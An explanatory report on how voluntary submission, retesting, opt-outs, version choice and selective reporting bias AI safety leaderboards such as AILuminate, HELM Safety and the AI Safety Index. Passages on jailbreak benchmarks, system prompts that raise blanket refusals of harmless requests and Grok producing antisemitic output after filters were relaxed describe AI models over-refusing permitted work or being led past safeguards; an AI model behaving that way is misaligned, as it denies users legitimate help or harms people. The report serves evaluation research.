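# Selection effects in voluntary-submission AI safety leaderboards

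## How models get onto safety leaderboards

A safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks or grades AI models by their results on safety tests. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the most common kind of test, the organisation that runs the leaderboard (the operator) sends a model a long list of prompts, including requests for help with crimes or self-harm, and counts the unsafe replies. The violation rate is the share of prompts that get an unsafe reply.

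A selection effect arises when the results on a leaderboard differ systematically from all existing results because someone chose which models to enter, which version to test, how many times to test it or what to publish. On several leaderboards, the model's developer makes or influences at least one of these choices and has an interest in the outcome.

### What the boards measure and who uses them

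AILuminate, run by the industry association MLCommons, is a typical example. It tests chatbots in twelve hazard categories, from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation and unqualified medical advice. The official version has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, and a group of specially tuned models classifies the replies. Each chatbot gets one of five grades. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that most of these are relative to a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as that system, "Fair" more than 1.5 times and "Poor" more than three times. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, a violation rate below 0.1%. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the English results by name and grade (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Very Good; GPT-4o, Good), with links to the details.

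Other boards measure safety differently. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, Stanford University, 2024) combines five existing tests. One is a multiple-choice test of social bias. In the other four, two language models rate how harmful each reply is. The final score is the mean of the five, from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs a board described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable trick that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies on 37 indicators, only some of which are test scores.

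*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists the intended readers as developers, firms that build products on other companies' models, and standards bodies and policymakers. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced a board for Microsoft's customers, who can weigh safety there alongside quality and cost. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of public procurement. Grades also reach the press through company publicity, and MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* supply a sample sentence for announcing one.

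Outsiders rely on safety leaderboards partly because developers publish few safety results themselves. Almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but few report on safety and related tests, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. The few public scores are therefore often reused. The AI Index reprints results from both HELM Safety and AILuminate, and the Future of Life Institute uses HELM Safety scores in its company grades, so bias in which models get onto a leaderboard can carry over into other publications.

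### The path of one entry

Suppose a developer wants an AILuminate grade for a chatbot it is about to release. It has three checkpoints, which are saved states of the model's weights from different points in training, and could release each with or without a filter that blocks unsafe replies, making six variants. MLCommons counts each variant as a separate system under test. A system under test is the complete, fixed setup that turns a prompt into a reply, so changing any part of it creates a different system. The setup includes any filters, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

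Developers can practise before taking the official test. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts, balanced so that a system should score about the same on them as on the hidden set, and advises developers not to train on them. Developers can run an offline practice test in-house repeatedly as they adjust a system. An online practice test runs about half of the full prompt set through the same private evaluator as the official test, and MLCommons says its results very closely approximate the official ones. A developer can therefore learn the likely grade of all six variants before submitting any of them for an official grade.

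The developer then submits one variant. MLCommons sends the system every hidden prompt and returns a grade report, without a log of the individual failures. The developer decides whether to publish the grade. If it does, the public sees one line in a table, without the number of practice runs or any record of the five variants that weren't submitted. It therefore helps to count submissions separately from published results. A submission is one model version that has gone through a board's test, whether or not its score is published.

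Selection can enter this path at four points: who takes part, which version, how many tries and which results appear.

When AILuminate launched, its operator, MLCommons, mostly decided who took part. Ghosh and colleagues report that it included the four companies of greatest public interest (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and gave one company priority for each additional language, such as Mistral for French. It also added an older model, OLMo, as a control to show how hard the test was. Companies that sponsored the work, however, could choose whether to appear, so a sponsor that expected a poor grade could stay out.

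MLCommons worked with each company to choose one "cutting edge" model and one cheaper or more accessible model. The same model can earn different grades in different configurations. Stanford HAI notes that Mistral Large received "Very Good" with external guardrails and "Good" without them. MLCommons forbids developers to advertise a grade for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those it tested, but developers still have a say in which system is tested.

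Ghosh and colleagues are unusually open about the number of tries developers get. Their paper lists ways a benchmark can fail, along with possible remedies and whether version 1.0 had adopted each one. For the problem of systems being tested in conditions that do not match real use, they record that MLCommons requires users' default settings. They also list a limit on the number of evaluations per developer, and mark it as not adopted.

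Developers also have some control over which results appear, since MLCommons keeps an opt-out list of systems whose developers prohibited testing or asked for their results to be omitted. The ban on publicising practice results stops companies from advertising flattering unofficial scores, but it also keeps bad practice scores hidden. For a draft version in Chinese, MLCommons published the grades of fifteen systems under numbers instead of names. Three were graded "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". Readers can see the spread of these results but can't use them to choose a product.

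### How admission rules differ

Some leaderboard operators invite developers to submit models. Hugging Face's *An Introduction to AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard* (2024) announced the clearest example, a board from the Secure Learning Lab, a university research group. Anyone with a suitable public model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, could enter it through a submission panel. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* invites developers to submit their own models to a newer safety board and other people to suggest existing ones.

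Two schemes outside safety have very different rules for listing results. In Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), contributors submit finished results, and a badge marks those that others can reproduce. By contrast, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) describes leaderboards with private prompts, which covered coding, mathematics, instruction following and multilingual ability at launch. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services, by default lists a model only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts. Neither scheme provides evidence about safety scores, but the operator of a safety leaderboard could adopt either rule.

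| Board | Date of the rule | Who picks the models | Who runs the test | Can a developer withhold a result? | Can a developer retest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 2025 | MLCommons picks companies, companies help pick models, sponsors may opt in | MLCommons | Yes, on request | Repeated practice runs; version 1.0 adopted no cap on evaluations |
| HELM Safety | November 2024; frozen June 2026 | Stanford, by performance on capability tests | Stanford | No provision for it | No route for developers; no new evaluations since June 1, 2026 |
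| AI Security Leaderboard | July 2026 | FAR.AI | FAR.AI | No provision for it | No route for developers; FAR.AI plans to add new models |
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Future of Life Institute, partly from Arena rankings | Seven outside experts grade the evidence | Not the grade; survey answers are voluntary | A new edition about twice a year |
| AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard | January 2024 | Anyone with a suitable public model | The operator | No stated rule | No stated limit |
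| SEAL Leaderboards (general ability) | May 2024 | Scale AI; developers may ask to join | Scale AI | No stated rule | Not by default; exceptions appear greyed out |
| Community Evals (general) | February 2026 | Any contributor | Whoever submits the result | Yes, by not submitting it | Yes, in private |

Few of these boards are purely voluntary or purely independent. AILuminate mixes operator choice, negotiation, sponsorship and opt-out, and the mix has changed over time. In spring 2025 MLCommons announced a policy under which it notifies developers that they will be included and gives them a practice test, while trying to cover as much of the market as it can. HELM Safety and FAR.AI's board come closest to independence, but they too are selected samples. Stanford began with 24 models that did well on capability tests, and the board's data had grown to 81 models by version 1.17.0, according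 to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out adding new evaluations. FAR.AI started with four models and found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold.

Selection is usually less of a worry when the leaderboard's operator chooses the models, because the operator chooses before seeing the safety scores and developers cannot withdraw bad results afterwards. Results from a board of highly capable models reveal little about obscure ones, but nobody has filtered the results within the list. The Future of Life Institute's index is harder to judge. The institute chose its nine companies partly from the rankings of Arena, a board of general quality whose policy on private testing is itself in dispute, and kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered.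 The four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) stayed in the table but took the four lowest places. It is unclear whether companies with weaker safety practices were less likely to respond or whether failing to respond lowered their grades, since the answers serve as evidence for the grades and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

The different rules reflect different views of what developers will do. MLCommons believes developers have little or no long-term incentive to cheat on AILuminate. But Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said when he endorsed Scale AI's leaderboards that companies have an incentive to game leaderboards in general to outdo each other. Selection can also happen without cheating. A developer that tries six variants and enters the safest may be doing what a customer would want, provided it also sells that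 variant.

### Bias and random error

A published score can differ from the true value because of random error or bias. Random error varies between runs and averages out over many of them, while bias shifts scores in one direction and is not removed by repeating the test.

If a chatbot's true violation rate is 2%, a test of 1,000 prompts, the number AILuminate has for each hazard, should find 20 violations on average, but the count will vary by chance. The standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, so a result of 1.6% or 2.4% would be unremarkable. With 12,000 prompts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.13 points. These calculations assume that the prompts are independent draws and that the evaluator makes no mistakes. If the evaluator overlooks one unsafe reply in five, the measured rate will centre on 1.6% instead of 2%, however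 many prompts the test has.

Selection can bias a table even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Suppose ten developers have one chatbot each, with true violation rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. The test measures all ten exactly, and the five developers with the worst results keep them private. The published average is 3%, while the average of all ten is 5.5%. Every published score is correct, and comparisons between listed chatbots are sound, but the table is misleading as a guide to the whole field. A buyer will think that 3% is typical, and the chatbot with a 5% rate will rank last although it is safer than five of its nine competitors.

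Selecting the best of several tries turns random error into bias. If a developer runs six variants through 1,000 prompts each, and all six have a true violation rate of 2%, one of them may well produce only 15 violations. Publishing "1.5%" for that variant reports the count accurately but understates the true rate. The published rate is likely to be too low whenever the developer picks the lowest of six results.

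On a leaderboard with relative grades, which models participate can also change the grades of the others. MLCommons builds its reference system from two of the best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference has a violation rate of 1%, a chatbot with a rate of 1.4% is graded "Good". If a safer small model then joins and lowers the reference rate to 0.8%, the same chatbot drops to "Fair" even though it hasn't changed.

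Small distortions matter most where scores are close together, as they are on HELM Safety. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, so a shift of one or two hundredths can move a model several places.

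## Which developers and models are missing

In September 2025 the English table of AILuminate contained 15 systems from seven developers. MLCommons graded four of them "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". The "Poor" went to OLMo, the control model. Both "Fair" grades went to Mistral models running without output moderation, which filters a model's replies. The same models earned "Good" with it. Every company in the table therefore had at least one system graded "Good" or better, so a reader could easily conclude that commercial chatbots generally reach that level.

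The table includes five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) but not Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI or Z.ai. The launch rules partly explain these absences because they favoured sponsors and four large American companies. The rules also gave priority to one company per language, which could have brought in a Chinese developer because a Chinese version was already planned, but Ghosh and colleagues name only Mistral.

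Newer models are missing too. All 15 systems use models from 2024. Stanford HAI's account of the English results seems to come from a later version of the table, since it adds Microsoft's Phi 4 and puts Mistral Large one grade higher with and without moderation. The Claude models in it are still from the 3.5 series, but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026.

The French table has only three graded systems, but MLCommons names three others that met its inclusion requirements and do not appear in the table: Grok-3-Preview from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and Llama 3.3 49b Nemotron Super from NVIDIA. The page does not specify which developers prohibited testing and which asked for their results to be omitted. The English table of September 2025 had no such list, so readers could not tell whether an absent developer had refused or MLCommons had never approached it.

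MLCommons withholds the names of the systems in its draft tests. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers 39 systems, identified only by number, and compares each one's grade on ordinary harmful prompts with its grade under jailbreak attempts. Thirty-five systems did worse under attack, and five of them fell from "Good" to "Poor". A buyer whose supplier advertises a "Good" grade cannot find out whether the product is one of those five. MLCommons planned a full release for the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still described the test as a draft. Its policy for unfinished tests is to concentrate on open-weight models, which anyone can download, so these results probably reveal little about closed products such as ChatGPT.

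The number of systems with a public, named grade is therefore small compared with the number tested. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* put the total tested at 109 models across all AILuminate tests in May 2026. The English table of September 2025 names 15 systems, including all three in the French table.

Comparing the anonymous results with the named ones gives a rough check on whether named tables filter out bad grades. In the anonymous draft Chinese test, 13 of the 15 systems earned "Good" or better. In the named English table, 12 of 14 did, excluding OLMo. The shares are almost the same, so they show no sign of filtering. But this evidence is weak, because the languages and models differ and MLCommons lists the same three opt-outs for the Chinese test as for the French one.

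### Reasons for opting out

Developers that expect a bad grade have an obvious reason to ask for it to be left out, and they can use the practice test that MLCommons offers to estimate their grade beforehand.

The three missing systems may be absent for reasons other than poor results. A company may prohibit benchmarking in its terms of service before anyone has run a test, so there would be no grade to hide. Grok-3-Preview was a preview, and a company may not want a lasting grade for a version it is about to replace. Other companies may disagree with the method or have a general policy of not taking part.

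The Chinese test gives some support to these innocent explanations. Its grades were anonymous, so a company that only feared seeing its name beside a bad grade had little to gain by staying out. However, MLCommons may have copied one opt-out list to both pages. Hostility towards the benchmark also seems an unlikely reason for NVIDIA's absence, since the AILuminate paper's first author works there and MLCommons lists the company as a member of its working group. Neither xAI nor Tencent is on that list.

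Outside evidence about xAI is mixed. Grok 4 has the lowest score of any 2025 model in Stanford HAI's chart of HELM Safety results, which makes a poor AILuminate grade for an earlier Grok more plausible. But Stanford HAI also compared which models come with published results on nine popular capability tests, such as mathematics and coding, and Grok 4.1 had none. When a company publishes few results of any kind, missing safety results are weaker evidence of a safety problem.

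### How missing scores distort a table

The distortion depends on how many scores are missing and on how closely the reasons for their absence relate to the scores themselves. The simplest case is one in which the least safe models all stay out. Suppose that safety scores across all models follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that higher scores are safer. If the lowest share m of models is missing, the mean of the visible scores is

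μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − m),

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share m of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. If the worst 30% stay out, z is −0.52 and φ(z) is 0.348. Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.50, so the visible mean is half a standard deviation too high. On a board with a true mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.04, readers would see an average of 0.92.

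| Share missing (the least safe models) | Rise in the visible mean | Standard deviation of visible scores | Where the true median model appears to stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20σ | 0.84σ | 44th percentile |
| 20% | 0.35σ | 0.76σ | 38th percentile |
| 30% | 0.50σ | 0.70σ | 29th percentile |
| 50% | 0.80σ | 0.60σ | At the bottom |

The last column follows from counting. If the least safe share m of all models is missing, a model that is safer than a share p of all models appears safer than only (p − m) / (1 − m) of the visible ones. For example, if the worst 30 of 100 models are missing, the model in 50th place is now 50th out of 70 and looks well below average. The model in the middle of the visible table is safer than about 65% of all 100 models.

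Missing scores also make developers look more alike than they are. With 30% missing, the visible scores have about 70% of the true standard deviation.

Opt-outs will rarely be this systematic, because developers may not know their scores exactly and some stay out for unrelated reasons. Suppose the decision to stay out depends instead on another normally distributed quantity, such as a practice score, that has a correlation of ρ with the official score. The mean then rises by ρ times the figure in the table. With 30% missing and a correlation of 0.5, it rises by a quarter of a standard deviation. If opting out is unrelated to safety, ρ is zero and the average is unbiased. An opt-out list can show what share is missing, but nobody can calculate ρ without the unpublished scores.

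An analyst can instead make no assumption about why the scores are missing. The analyst fills every gap with the worst possible score, then with the best, and reports the two averages as bounds. Suppose seven out of ten models have published scores that average 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the other three all scored 0, the average for the ten would be 0.65, and if they all scored 1, it would be 0.95. The width of this range equals the share of missing models times the width of the scale, so testing more prompts cannot narrow it.

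Assuming a plausible minimum score for the three missing models narrows the range of possible averages. The lowest score in Stanford HAI's HELM Safety chart is 0.63. If none of the missing models scored below that, the average of all ten lies between 0.84 and 0.95. This range is only as reliable as the assumed minimum.

The same method works for grades and ranks. All three graded systems in AILuminate's French table earned "Good" or better. Three other qualifying systems opted out, so the share of all qualifying systems at that level could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Mistral Large with moderation, the only French system graded "Very Good", could rank anywhere from first to fourth of six. Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, now tied for second, could fall to a tie for fifth. These ranges can't be calculated for the September 2025 English table, because MLCommons did not publish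 how many qualifying systems were missing.

### Choosing which tests to report

Developers also report safety results in the documents that accompany a new model, where they can choose which tests to include as well. Leaving out a test is the same kind of selection as leaving out a model, but it removes only one of the model's results instead of all of them.

Stanford HAI drew up two such grids for seven leading models. One covers the nine capability tests already mentioned, and the other nine tests of safety and related qualities, including BBQ for social bias, HarmBench for harmful requests and StrongREJECT for resistance to jailbreaks. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 safety results. Three of the five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large had one each. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 had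 none.

Readers can compare very little with so few results. GPT-5.2 is the only one of the seven models with a reported StrongREJECT score, so readers cannot rank it against the other six on that test.

Stanford HAI cautions that the gaps do not necessarily mean developers neglect safety, because they also run internal evaluations and have people attack their own models. They rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. Some gaps also exist because some properties are hard to measure uniformly. A fairness test designed for hiring software, for instance, may be useless in a hospital. Stanford HAI considers refusals of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks easier to measure uniformly, so difficulty of measurement is a weaker excuse for omitting the tests that matter most to a safety leaderboard.

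Selective reporting can make every developer look good at once. For example, two developers might each run a model on the same four tests, scored from 0 to 100. The first model scores 90, 80, 40 and 30, and the second scores 30, 40, 80 and 90, so both average 60 across all four. If each developer reports only its two best results, both models show an average of 85. A reader would overestimate both models and couldn't compare them, because no test would have scores from both.

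Omitting tests skews an average in the same way as omitting models. If a developer runs nine comparable tests and drops its three worst results, the average of the remaining six will be about half a standard deviation too high. The more tests there are, the easier it is for a developer to find some on which its model scores well. MLCommons prevents this within AILuminate by requiring an official test to cover all twelve hazard categories. A developer whose model does well on violent crime but badly on self-harm cannot submit it for violent crime alone, but can skip AILuminate and publish results from another test.

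### Who answered the AI Safety Index survey

The AI Safety Index handles missing information differently, since it still grades companies that don't respond. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a 35-question survey about whistleblower protection, outside testing before release, internal use of AI and safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and ranked first to fifth in that order. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

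If responding were unrelated to grades, the five respondents would have had only a 1 in 126 chance of taking the top five places, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Weaker companies may avoid the survey, or not responding may lower a company's grade.

The institute sets no fixed penalty for not responding to its survey. Responding is one of ten indicators in a domain called Information Sharing, and the expert reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of six domain scores. If the reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, responding could change a company's overall score by at most 4.3 / (10 × 6), or 0.07 points, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. That would be enough to reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), the highest-placed company that did not respond, but not to lift xAI (0.65) above Z.ai. Not responding may also lower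 a company's score indirectly, because reviewers had less evidence of good practice from the four companies that did not answer.

The Current Harms domain helps separate the two explanations because the survey matters little there. It covers results on outside safety tests, protection against harmful fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, incidents and military use, which are not the survey's main subjects. Converted to points, the five respondents' grades in this domain average 1.8 and the other four average 0.6. This suggests that the companies that did not respond really were weaker on average. Alibaba Cloud, which also did not respond, is an exception, since its C- equals Z.ai's grade and beats Meta's D-. Inferring from silence alone that Alibaba Cloud was worse than Meta on current harms would have been wrong by the reviewers' judgement.

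Nine companies are too few for firm conclusions, and knowing which of them had responded may have influenced reviewers in every domain. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

### Why silence should be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers should assume the worst when a seller could prove its product's quality but does not. If buyers do this, sellers have a reason to disclose everything.

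Suppose five developers each have a chatbot, with violation rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five rates but not which chatbot has which.

If all five stay silent, buyers expect a rate of 3% from each, so the developers with rates of 1% and 2% publish to show that theirs are lower. Buyers then expect an average of 4% from the remaining three, so the developer with 3% publishes too. The average for the last two is 4.5%, so the developer with 4% also publishes. Only the developer with 5% is left, and buyers can work out its rate whether or not it publishes. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, selection by opt-out would do no harm, and laws that compel disclosure would be unnecessary.

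The argument needs several assumptions:

- Developers cannot publish false results.
- Every developer has a result, and buyers know this.
- Publishing is free.
- Everyone agrees on which results are better.
- Buyers notice when a developer is silent and draw the right conclusion.

A modest failure of one assumption can keep many developers from publishing their scores. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores safer. Each developer compares its score with the one buyers would assume if it didn't publish, and publishes if its score is above a threshold, t. If all the assumptions hold, t falls to zero. The table shows what happens when one assumption fails and the others hold.

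| Failure | Condition that sets the threshold | Who stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs as much as losing 10 points | t − 10 = t/2 | Developers scoring below 20 |
| Half of buyers assume a silent developer is average | t = ½ × 50 + ½ × t/2 | Developers scoring below 33 |
| Half of developers have no score, and buyers cannot tell which | t = average of all silent developers | Developers with a score below 41 |

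In the first row, developers that don't publish have an average score of t/2, so publishing is worthwhile only when a developer's score minus the cost of publishing exceeds t/2. In the second row, buyers expect a developer that doesn't publish to have a score equal to a weighted average of 50 (the naive estimate) and t/2 (the correct one).

The third row illustrates a result from Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Developers with bad scores can hide among those that have no score. Suppose a share p of developers have a score, and they keep it private if it is below a threshold t. The silent group then consists of a share 1 − p with no score, whose true average is 50, and a share p × t/100 with a low score, whose average is t/2. Setting t equal to the average of the silent group gives a threshold of 41 when p is one half. Even if 90% of developers have a score,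 the threshold is 24, so almost a quarter of those with scores keep them private.

### Evidence from experiments and health plans

In laboratory experiments, people often fail to treat silence as bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a disclosure game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

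In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should guess 1 when a sender is silent. In the experiment, senders tended to reveal high numbers and withhold low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender was silent. Senders anticipated this fairly accurately, so hiding low numbers was sensible. Receivers became more sceptical with repeated feedback on the true numbers.

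The laboratory game met most of the theory's assumptions. Senders always had a number, revealing it was free and both players knew the rules. The failure came mainly from how receivers interpreted silence. Buyers of chatbots face a harder task, because they may not know that a test took place. They also seldom get the kind of feedback that made receivers more sceptical, since they may never learn what a withheld score was.

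American health insurance provides evidence from a real market. In the 1990s the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a nonprofit, collected comparable quality scores from health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurance plans that provide care through a network of doctors. Plans could choose whether to make their scores public. In *Relationship Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMOs' Subsequent Public Disclosure of Quality-of-Care Scores* (2002), Danny McCormick, David Himmelstein and colleagues found that, among plans that had published their scores, those with low scores were much more likely than those with high scores to stop publishing in later years.

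A safety leaderboard would look much like this if developers could withdraw after a bad grade. This is also unusually good evidence of selection, because earlier public scores were available for the plans that later stopped publishing theirs. AILuminate's opt-outs have no earlier public grades to check.

*Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (Jin, 2005) studied voluntary disclosure by HMOs from 1991 to 1998. Plans seemed to use disclosure to distinguish themselves from their rivals, and disclosure rates were lower in highly competitive markets. Competition among AI companies therefore does not guarantee that more of them will publish safety scores.

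### Which assumptions hold for AI safety

The assumption that developers cannot publish false results holds best when someone else runs the test, as MLCommons does for official AILuminate grades. The Future of Life Institute relies on company reports that it cannot independently verify. Results in a developer's own release documents are similarly hard to verify unless outsiders can repeat the test.

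Buyers usually do not know whether a developer that publishes no result has one. An empty cell in Stanford HAI's grid could mean that the developer never ran the test or that it did and disliked the score. MLCommons' opt-out list is ambiguous in the same way, although only companies that asked for results to be omitted are likely to have something to hide. By Dye's argument, this uncertainty protects developers with bad scores, because sceptical readers cannot tell them apart from developers with no score.

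Publishing also has drawbacks, since a developer can advertise an AILuminate grade only for the exact system that MLCommons tested. Ghosh and colleagues warn that even an accidental breach of the benchmark's rules can lead to a permanent ban. A developer that updates its chatbot every few weeks might reasonably decide not to publish a middling grade.

People also disagree about which results are better. AILuminate does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could do very well on it. MLCommons considers such a system an outlier, but customers may still suspect that a very good grade comes with needless refusals. Some companies advertise their permissiveness. In July 2025 xAI relaxed Grok's safety filters to make its answers more provocative, according to Stanford HAI, and the chatbot soon produced antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. A company that wants to attract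 users with "unfiltered" answers may see little benefit in publishing a violation rate, whether high or low.

Recent changes in transparency do not look like unravelling either. If silence were harming developers more than before, one would expect disclosure to rise, but Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This is only indirect evidence about safety results, because much of the index covers topics such as training data and computing power.

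The last assumption, that readers notice when a developer is missing, depends partly on how the operator presents the results. The English AILuminate table of September 2025 omitted xAI and DeepSeek, so readers would have noticed their absence only if they already had those companies in mind. A list of opt-outs makes such gaps visible, but that may not be enough to get developers to take part. Four companies did not answer the AI Safety Index survey even though the institute names those that do not respond.

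## Which version of a model is tested

A developer that agrees to appear on a leaderboard must also settle which version of its model the operator will test, because one model name can cover many systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, compares R1 with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and uses the November 2024 version to judge replies. MLCommons's English AILuminate table of September 2025 has a single entry for "GPT-4o (API)", with no date. (An API is the connection through which customers' programs send prompts to a model on the developer's servers.) The table dates its two Claude entries but lists "Gemini 1.5 Pro (API, with option)" without naming the option.

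### What each choice does to a score

Versions of a model can differ in their weights. Training produces many checkpoints. Developers fine-tune some of them for particular uses and may compress the result to save memory. For example, AILuminate's entry for Llama 3.1 8b is an "FP8" version, which stores each number in eight bits.

System prompts change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 13 models on the same questions while varying the system prompt across eight families and three levels of clarity. When the prompts made models refuse more harmful requests, they did so mainly by making the models readier to refuse everything, rather than by helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse, without reliably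 improving their ability to tell the two apart.

The analysis used signal detection theory, and an example shows why the distinction matters for a leaderboard. Suppose each request produces a danger signal inside the model, and the model refuses when the signal exceeds a threshold. The signal averages 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the model answers 16% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If a new system prompt lowers the threshold to 0.5, the model answers 7% of harmful requests and refuses 31% of harmless ones. The distance between the two averages, which measures how well the model can tell the groups apart, is still 2. On a test made up only of harmful prompts, the violation rate would fall by more than half. If the reference system's violation rate were 16%, the model's AILuminate grade would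 rise from "Good" to "Very Good".

Leaderboard operators can check how much their results depend on the system prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research prompts, uses one neutral system prompt for its main comparison. It then reruns 36 of the research prompts on five models under four other framings, including one with no system prompt and one with an instruction to refuse when in doubt. A safety leaderboard could do similar reruns and publish the range of results beside each score.

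Filters can have a much larger effect, as DeepSeek's own measurements show. The company's official service checks each user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety rules to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and withdraws the reply if V3 finds a breach. DeepSeek put 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, to R1 and V3 with and without this filter, and GPT-4o sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and rejected. The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies apply.

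| System | Unsafe replies | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% |

R1 has the second-lowest rate of unsafe replies among the six models when DeepSeek's filter is on for both of its models, and the highest when it is off. Random error cannot explain this difference of almost 17 percentage points, since the standard deviation for 1,120 questions is about one point. DeepSeek had an interest in showing that its filter works, but it also published the unflattering results without the filter.

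With filtering, the share of questions that received a safe answer instead of a rejection fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, so the filter probably blocked some acceptable replies too. It removed 77% of R1's unsafe replies about illegal activity but only 54% of those involving discrimination, so no fixed adjustment would convert a score with a filter into a score without one.

A filter can also be too similar to the test's evaluator. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Llama Guard, a filter model based on a list of hazards that Meta developed with MLCommons. MLCommons suggests the same model as an evaluator for AILuminate's offline practice test. A developer that filtered replies with Llama Guard and then practised against it would see hardly any violations, because the filter would already have removed what the evaluator would flag. The official test uses a private evaluator, which should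 reduce this problem. But MLCommons built that evaluator by fine-tuning existing open ones, so it may still miss some of the same violations as the filter.

A model's safety score can also depend on whether its reasoning is shown. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a service can show or hide this text. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the unfiltered model a safety score of 35.0 out of 100 with the reasoning visible and 58.0 with it hidden, probably because the reasoning sometimes contains harmful material that the final answer leaves out. With the filter on, the scores rise to 89.3 and 96.3.

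### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta promoted a new model using the Chatbot Arena score of a different version. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a leaderboard that measures general quality. Visitors type a prompt, see two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as a free download on April 5. In its announcement, Meta praised the model's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick in second place. In the same list of highlights, Meta invited readers to download Maverick, but the downloadable version was not the experimental one.

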